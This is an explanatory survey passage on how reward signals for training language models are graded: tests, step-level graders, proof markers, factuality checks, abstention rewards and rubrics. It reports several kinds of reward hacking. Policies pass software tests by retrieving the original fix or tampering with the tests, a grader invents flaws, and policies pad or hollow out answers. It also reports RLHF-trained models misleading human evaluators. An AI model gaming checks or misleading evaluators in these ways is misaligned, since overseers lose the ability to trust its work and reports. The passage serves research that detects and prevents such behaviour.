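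Microsoft AI built more than 150 simulated environments, such as travel booking and inventory management, with 130,000 tasks. The reward covers the final state as well as aspects of tool use and the final answer. A language model splits each task into parts and grades them separately, so the policy can get partial credit.

### Passing without solving the task

A policy can also pass the tests without solving the task. Microsoft AI found three main ways this happened in its software tasks: searching the internet for the original fix, finding it in the project's stored history, and interfering with the tests. It responded by restricting internet access, deleting all history after the task's starting version of the code, and restoring any test files the policy changed. It also keeps the new tests out of the project until grading. These measures don't prevent every kind of interference, so a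 language model reviews the policy's actions and people check the cases it flags.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, took similar precautions and still found the agent taking shortcuts. In 4.32% of attempts, it retrieved material containing the solution. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall, so reinforcement learning would tend to make the behaviour more common.

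The team therefore added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network use and edits for suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward when it finds one. Because the policy can discover new shortcuts, the team reviews fresh attempts during training and updates the list of patterns. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
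|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The policy trained without the monitor looks better if passing tests is the only measure. But the improvement in the first row may be smaller than it appears, because the monitor was also used to flag suspicious passes. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor couldn't detect, passes that used it would count as honest.

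## Correctness of reasoning steps and proofs

A grader that checks only the final answer misses faulty reasoning, and it can't grade a proof, which has no final answer to compare. A process reward model instead scores each step of a response. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, researchers use this name for two kinds of grader. One counts a step as correct if it is valid, and the other if the model can often reach the right answer from there.

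### Steps that a person judges valid

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, uses three labels:

- neutral: the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to check
- positive: the step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution
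- negative: anything else

Labelers can rate a true step negative if it does so much at once that a reader can't easily check it. They saw the right final answer but no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

PRM800K's labelers stopped at the first negative step, so the dataset has no labels for what comes after a mistake. Other datasets label later steps, but their rules differ. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) marks every step after the first error as incorrect. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, an early error doesn't automatically make later steps wrong. *VersaPRM* (2025) lets a step count as good if it corrects an earlier mistake. A policy would gain from repairing its mistakes under *VersaPRM*'s rule, but not under *LeanPRM*'s.

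Validity can be hard to judge consistently outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) had a language model label the steps of a system that searches for information, then compared the labels with those of a stronger model. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added "new useful information".

### Steps that lead to the right answer

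Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, produced step labels automatically. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how often it reached the known answer:

label = continuations that reach the right answer / continuations sampled

If 6 of 8 continuations from a step succeed, the step's label is 0.75. A simpler version labels the step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

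Here is a response to the cookie problem, in which 16 people share four batches of two dozen cookies:

1. Four batches of 24 make 86 cookies.
2. Checking that, 4 × 24 is actually 96.
3. 96 ÷ 16 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies.

A person would mark step 1 as negative because it is false. But if 6 of 8 continuations from step 1 correct the error, as this response does, step 1 gets 0.75, or 1 under the simpler version. On a hard problem, a valid first step can get 0 if the model can't finish the solution. The label depends on the model's ability as well as on the step.

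The chance of success is a sensible basis for choosing which unfinished solution to continue, but it is a poor measure of whether a reader can rely on the reasoning.

A variant by Setlur and colleagues, described in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), also rewards progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success. If a model always solved the cookie problem from the start but only 75% of the time after step 1, the progress term for step 1 would be −0.25. This would penalise the false step even though most continuations still reach the correct answer.

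Small samples make the labels noisy, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes. If the true chance of success is 75%, exactly 6 of 8 continuations succeed only about 31% of the time. More continuations take more compute, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces with a binary search. The search first tests the middle of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. Finding the error among 16 steps then takes 4 tests instead of 16.

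Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 arithmetic steps by hand. The simpler version of the automatic label matched their labels 86% of the time with four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, probably because each extra one is another chance to reach the right answer from a false step.

### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model usually has the same cross-entropy loss as an outcome reward model, but applies it once per step, with that step's own label:

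loss = −[label × log(p) + (1 − label) × log(1 − p)], added up over the steps

Here p is the score the grader gives the step. If the grader gives the false cookie step 0.9, the loss is 2.30 with the human label of 0 but only 0.65 with the continuation label of 0.75. Training pushes the score towards whichever label is used.

To rank whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores, commonly by taking the minimum, the product or the score of the last step. In this made-up example, each method ranks a different solution first.

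| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 for each of six steps | **0.90** | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.80 | **0.76** | 0.95 |
| C | 0.40, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.28 | **0.99** |

A ranks first by minimum score because it has no weak step. B ranks first by product, partly because it has fewer step scores to multiply. C ranks first by last score because it recovers after a bad start.

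If each score is the probability that a step is valid given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is valid. Lightman and colleagues used the product, but their results stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% whether they used the product or the minimum, and whether they counted neutral steps as good or bad.

Multiplying makes less sense for continuation scores, since each one already estimates how the whole solution will end. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the last score worked best for graders trained on continuation labels, and the product or minimum for graders trained on validity labels. But after the last step there is nothing left to continue, so the last score only estimates whether the final answer is right, and a developer who uses it is back to using an outcome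 reward model.

### Early results

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that step labels and final-answer labels led to similar accuracy on school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and found a clear advantage for step labels. Their process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

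The two graders had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large process reward model to label solutions for training smaller graders. Some of these graders got a label for each step, and others got one label for the whole solution. Step labels worked better with every amount of data tested. All of these tests used the graders to select solutions, not to train a policy.

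Wang, Li and colleagues trained policies with a reward after each step. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. They also found that a grader trained on their automatic labels was better than one trained on PRM800K. However, their dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models like the ones they tested, while the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4.

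### Choosing answers and finding errors

Both studies judged a grader by whether the solution it picked had the right final answer. A grader can do well on that test without noticing false steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore added ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the grader must find the first false step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is high only if the grader does well on both flawed and sound solutions. The researchers trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels.

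| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answer when choosing from 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. The differences are small in the first, where taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than any of the graders. Human labels gave the best results with the least data in the second test, where the differences are large.

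Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach the right answer through a false step. A grader that marks these solutions down scores lower when only the final answer counts. On such solutions in ProcessBench, a grader trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K.

Keeping only solutions where the continuations and the language model agreed on the location of the first error produced better labels but removed about 60% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on a larger dataset filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and picked a right answer 67.6% of the time.

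### Graders that write out their checks

These graders output only a score for each step. Later graders, including *StepWiser* (2025), which learned from continuation labels, write out their reasoning before they score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a grader can learn to find false steps without any step labels.

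The grader reads a solution, writes out its checks, labels each step and then judges the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote about the steps. Careful checking tends to lead to the right verdict, so training makes careful checking more likely.

One problem is to evaluate 0 raised to a very large power. The solution correctly states that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1, but wrongly concludes that the answer is 1. The rule doesn't apply because 0 is the base here, not the exponent. A model that wrote out its checks identified this mistake and marked the step as wrong.

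Fan and colleagues compared several ways of turning the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, into a grader.

| Method | Labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | None | 63.8 |
| Trained to output scores (SCAN) | Continuations | 61.7 |
| Trained to output scores (ImplicitPRM) | Right or wrong for 3,200 whole solutions | 26.7 |
| Trained to write out its checks | Right or wrong for 3,200 whole solutions | 77.7 |

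A version built on a model already trained to reason scored 85.2. Prompting alone worked well, so the model evidently had much of its ability to check steps before training.

The method depends on a close link between the steps and the outcome. Fan and colleagues found smaller gains on records of AI agents' work, where the same model improved only from 42.5% to 45.0% at finding the first error. The link is also weaker when a solution reaches the right answer despite a false step. A grader that correctly rejects such a solution receives no reward if its verdict has to match whether the final answer is correct.

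### Marking a written proof

A proof can fail because of one gap, even if every other step is sound, so graders of proofs usually judge the whole text. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one at DeepSeek using a short marking scheme:

- 1: complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified
- 0.5: sound overall, but with minor errors or omitted details
- 0: a fatal error or critical gap

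Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on this scale. The grader had to list the problems in each proof and then give a score, and its reward depended on how close that score was to the mathematician's:

reward = 1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|

This left a loophole. A grader could invent a flaw in a proof that deserved 0.5, score the proof 0.5 and still earn the full reward. A policy trying to fix the invented flaw would learn nothing useful.

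DeepSeek closed the loophole with a second grader that checks the first one's criticisms. Mathematicians rated a sample of the criticisms on whether the problems were real and whether they justified the first grader's score, and the second grader learned from those ratings. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, so an invented flaw could bring the reward down to 0.

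The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The second grader scored that quality and also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise could come from criticisms that score higher without being better.

The policy writes a proof and then assesses it on the same scale. If the response has the required format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-criticism

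The policy gets a small reward for honestly assessing a bad proof and a much larger one for writing a good proof. If a proof deserves 0 and the policy gives itself 1, the reward is 0. If it gives itself 0 and explains the flaw correctly, the reward is 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1.

As the policy improved, its errors became harder for people to find. DeepSeek began labelling new proofs automatically by running the grader many times on each proof and having the second grader check any reported problems. A proof got a low score only if the second grader confirmed enough of these problems, and a 1 only if no run found a genuine problem. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

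For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, and mathematicians marked the results. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the second grader contributed.

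Other developers write a separate marking scheme for each problem. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 7-point schemes. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and mistakes that cap the score. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, applied the schemes during training.

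Such a scheme gives credit for incomplete proofs. However, a valid proof that takes another route may never establish that the sequence is bounded, and a grader that follows the scheme literally would deny it those 4 points. The grading prompt in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) states that the reference solution is "not necessarily the only valid solution", but it also requires the grader to follow the marking scheme.

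A grader's strictness can still vary when it has a marking scheme. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested models with saved notes from earlier conversations. Notes about being rigorous lowered the grades all five models gave to 462 strong proofs, even when the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Notes about empathy raised the grades two of the models gave to flawed proofs.

### Proofs that a program checks

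A formal proof can be checked without relying on judgement. The author writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions and earlier results. The reward can then be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups acceptance by a proof checker with running code and winning games, as rewards that don't need a person to judge each new response.

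Formal checking can also produce labels for graders of ordinary written proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof in both English and Lean. They labeled the steps before the first one that Lean rejected "correct" and the rest "incorrect". This produced 152,005 step labels without human annotation.

Lean can reject a mathematically correct step because of how it is written, for example if it applies a rule in the wrong direction. When a language model reviewed 30 rejected steps of that type, it judged 28 mathematically sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed proofs whose first failure came from the formal writing. Some errors remained, since the reviewer also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest categories they kept.

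They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on either these labels or PRM800K.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of a proof labelled correctly (LeanPRM-Bench) | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Olympiad proofs judged fully correct or not (IMO-GradingBench) | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| First false step found (ProcessBench F1) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

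Lean labels helped most on proofs, while PRM800K helped more on ProcessBench. This may be partly because ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while the Lean labels can mark a true step as wrong for lacking justification. Larger models did better on Olympiad proofs without any special training, with Claude Fable 5.1 reaching 85.4%.

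Even when a proof is formal, someone has to judge whether the statement it proves means what its author intended. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A correct formal statement is that for every number n there is a prime greater than n. If the author leaves out "greater than n", the statement only requires a prime to exist, and Lean will accept a proof that gives the number 2. A policy that writes its own statements could learn to make them easy in this way. Developers can prevent this by supplying the statement themselves, but if theirs contains a mistake, the policy will still be rewarded for proving the wrong theorem. They also have to reject proofs that add assumptions or use `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof that Lean accepts with only a warning.

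## Correctness of factual statements

Biographies and news summaries have no equivalent of a proof checker. Graders first have to choose among at least three meanings of "correct": the statements are true, a given source supports them, or the model indicates where it lacks information.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the usual names for two kinds of error. A factuality error conflicts with what is known about the world, and a faithfulness error conflicts with the supplied text or instructions. A grader can catch one kind and miss the other. Suppose an article about Marie Curie mentions only her 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and a summary of it says that she won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The statement is true, but nothing in the article supports the part about chemistry, so a grader that checks the web would accept it and a grader that checks the article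 would reject it. If the article instead misprinted the year as 1904, and the summary's only error was to repeat the misprint, the web grader would reject the summary and the article grader would accept it.

Honesty depends on what the model knows as well as what it writes. A model that doesn't know when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry may confidently guess 1911. The answer is correct, but the confidence isn't justified. A grader can't tell this from one response, so rewards for honesty are designed so that unjustified confidence lowers the model's score over many questions.

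### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. The standard way to grade one has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each stating one fact.
2. A search program retrieves documents that bear on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the documents support the claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total.

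A policy can raise this score by saying less or by changing the subject. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives an example of the second. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the paper's policy answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

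Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = supported claims / (total claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × preferred

The second term rewards detail. In the third, "preferred" is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much these terms count.

The table applies the formula to four hypothetical answers about Wildes, with μ = 0.1 and a judge that prefers only the first two. The last column assumes a checklist of 16 facts that a good answer would contain.

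| Answer | Claims supported | Share supported | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Checklist covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography with errors | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| The same, with 12 doubtful claims deleted | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 0.50 |
| One safe sentence | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| One safe sentence and 47 facts about immigration law | 48 of 48 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.06 |

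Deleting claims raises the share of supported claims from 0.60 to 1.00, even though four of the deleted claims were true. The single sentence scores just as well. Meta added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also penalises very short answers. The detail term, however, favours longer answers. With λ = 0.1, the lecture on immigration law wins by a wide margin, and without the detail term it loses by only 0.01.

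The scores in the checklist column reveal both tricks because they measure how much of the expected content an answer includes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the share of relevant facts that an answer covers to the share of its claims that are true. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards answers for covering key points written for each question. A person or model has to decide which facts matter, and this is a judgement about helpfulness as much as truth.

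### What happened when policies trained on these scores

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of its reward. Meta started from the claim checker VeriScore, which took about two minutes per answer. Running the checks in parallel cut this to under five seconds. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

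| Terms in the reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
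| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version cut the number of unsupported claims. The second and third rows have the best factual scores, but GPT-4o rated those answers below the untrained model's, and Meta's researchers found that general statements barely relevant to the question had inflated the counts. The researchers chose the version without the detail term as their main model. Training on the share alone didn't shorten the answers in this experiment, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator.

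No person checked these answers, and Meta's researchers cite an estimate that human checking costs $4 per answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran the method and found that the preference term did little to stop padding. For every method that produces long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims, and Meta's reward rose with the number of such claims.

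In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward instead of a count. Their grader checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with two others.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Win rate in general chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7% |
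| A language model's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Rewarding overall quality made the answers less factual. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy had mostly dropped the claims it was likely to get wrong.

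The reward alone doesn't require those 8.6 correct claims, though. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. An answer that states no facts always earns it. A separate penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour discourages the policy from leaving out facts to earn the reward. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened that penalty, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

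If a search finds no document that mentions a claim about an obscure person, a grader that looks for support counts the claim as wrong, which penalises true facts that the search missed. A grader that looks for contradictions accepts the same claim, so it also accepts invented details that nobody has written about.

### When "I don't know" pays

When a policy is rewarded only for matching the known answer, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so guessing earns more on average even if the policy has only a 5% chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that report only accuracy. In this literature, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists ten popular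 benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know".

A reward with three outcomes changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, and let p be the probability that the policy's answer is right:

expected reward for answering = p − (1 − p) × c

The expected reward for answering is above 0, the reward for abstaining, when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. To set a threshold t, a developer can make the penalty t / (1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives 2 for 75%, but that penalty would put the threshold at 67%.) The paper proposes stating the threshold in the question, since no single threshold suits every use.

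Models already have some kind of confidence threshold for answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of about 39% when the prompt gave no threshold. By the formula above, a policy would behave this way if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63 points.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared them with models that earned −1 for abstaining as well. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. The two-outcome reward scores them equally, so the policy learns nothing, while the three-outcome reward moves the policy towards abstaining. If the group also contains several right answers, the average three-outcome reward rises above 0 and the policy moves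 away from abstaining. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two outcomes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three outcomes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the two-outcome reward, the three-outcome reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and the share of right answers by 7.8. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. Wei and colleagues' main measure of truthfulness, right answers minus wrong ones, has the same weights as their reward, so it was bound to favour their method. With a threshold of 10% instead of 50%, the two-outcome model would score higher.

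The all-or-nothing reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* goes further and gives an abstention 1, the same as a right answer, so answering can never earn more than abstaining, however confident the policy is. Even so, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in the PopQA test set and 27.5% in GPQA, again because of the penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, it was as accurate as before, so training had not erased its knowledge.

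*KARL* (2026) describes how a policy trained with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can come to abstain every time. All its responses then receive the same reward, so learning stops. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results with moderate rewards for abstaining, which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

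Errors in the answer key also matter more here. If the key lacks a valid alternative name, the policy loses a point for a correct answer that uses that name, and it would score better by abstaining on a question it can answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a policy can answer and state how confident it is. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out, subtracts a penalty for misjudged confidence:

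reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and confidence lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Claiming a confidence of 1 earns 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, which averages 0.40. Claiming 0.5 averages 0.45, and claiming 0.7 averages 0.49, the highest average possible. Scoring rules like this one, where reporting the true probability is the best strategy, are called proper.

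When the policy reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability that its answer is right, so the policy still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the penalty is the logarithmic loss used to train outcome reward models, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.23 on average, even with honest confidence. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the policy would gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose.

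*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the squared penalty can be derived by taking a reward for answering only above a confidence threshold, and abstaining otherwise, and averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A policy trained this way doesn't need the user's threshold, because the user can apply it to the stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines a broader family of rewards, in which the reward for a correct answer can vary with confidence, and finds reward hacking on practical datasets.

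### Microsoft AI's reward for honesty

Microsoft AI defines honesty as producing correct responses when the model knows the answer and hedging appropriately when it doesn't. It adds that the model shouldn't hedge too much, since a policy can minimise its errors by making fewer claims. The training questions are of three kinds:

- established facts, which a grader can check against a reference answer
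- obscure facts, where Microsoft AI expects gaps in the model's knowledge and uses a search to produce the reference
- false premises, such as "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", where any direct answer is wrong

A language model judges how factual and confident each response is and sorts it into one of five categories. Microsoft AI describes the order of the rewards. The numbers below are made up to show the effect of that order.

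| Verdict | Reward | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | Highest | 1 |
| Unconfident and correct | Reduced | 0.5 |
| Not attempted | Neutral | 0 |
| Unconfident and incorrect | Smaller penalty | −0.5 |
| Confident and incorrect | Steepest penalty | −2 |

These values determine what "hedge appropriately" means. The policy does best to decline when its chance of being right is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and answer confidently above 75%. If the penalty for confident errors were −1 instead of −2, the upper threshold would fall to 50% and the policy would have no reason to hedge.

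The judge compares the response with a reference and has no access to the model's knowledge, so a confident guess that happens to be right earns the top reward. The policy learns honesty only to the extent that it can predict, before answering, which of its answers are likely to be right.

### When the judge can't check

All of these rewards assume a grader that can tell whether an answer is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the grader only imitates human judgement. The study's time limits applied to the people who evaluated the models before and after training, not to the labels used for training, although people often cite it as evidence that training on hurried human ratings teaches models to mislead.

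In the first task, Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One imitated people who had judged such arguments without a time limit, and the other learned from general preferences between chatbot responses. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests. This reward was meant to imitate human evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

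Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could read, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
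| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the additional outputs that evaluators approved were wrong. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

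In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the passage task. The program cut the passages so short during training that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the reward depended mainly on plausibility.

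They repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. They tested only one setting and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task had been cut, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

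Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They defended cutting the passages as common practice in popular training software, and said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. But their evaluators did have the passage, though only for three minutes, so the experiment is better evidence about graders that lack the source than about hurried raters. A grader without the source can only reward arguments for sounding correct, even if its score is called "correctness".

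## Correctness judged against a written rubric

Many questions in medicine, law and finance have no single right answer. Two doctors could advise the same patient differently and both be right, so a grader can't check responses against a single stored answer. Developers can instead use a rubric, which lists what a good response to that prompt should and shouldn't do and gives each criterion a weight. A response is correct to the extent that it meets the criteria.

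### The formula

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from physicians. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. Positive weights are for things a response should do, and negative weights are for things it shouldn't. A grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

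Suppose someone asks what to do about a headache after a fall. The rubric gives +5 for listing the warning signs of a serious injury, +3 for asking about blood-thinning medicine and −4 for recommending a painkiller that can worsen bleeding. A response that lists the warning signs and recommends the painkiller meets the first and last criteria. Its points are divided by 8, the total of the positive points, so it scores (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. Without the painkiller, it would score 0.625.

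A response that only recommends the painkiller scores −0.5. The benchmark keeps negative scores for individual conversations and limits only the overall average to between 0 and 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

PRBench is a similar benchmark for law and finance. When *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* used it for training, the reward came from a variant of the formula that can't go below 0:

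score = (sum of weights met − sum of negative weights) / (sum of positive weights − sum of negative weights)

With the headache rubric, the response that scored 0.125 now scores (1 + 4) / 12 = 0.42, and an empty response scores 0.33 instead of 0. The new formula shifts and rescales the scores of all responses to a prompt in the same way, so if the developer divides by the spread of the group's rewards, both formulas give exactly the same advantages.

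### Experts as authors

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. To weight a criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" (8 to 10) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10). Each criterion had to cover one thing and be clear enough that most readers could agree on whether a response met it. One negative criterion penalises discussing a section of US tax law that is irrelevant to the question.

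Other experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Experts were less consistent when they applied the criteria to responses, and two who graded the same responses had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.589. The language model o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.603. Even a carefully written rubric still leaves much to the grader's judgement.

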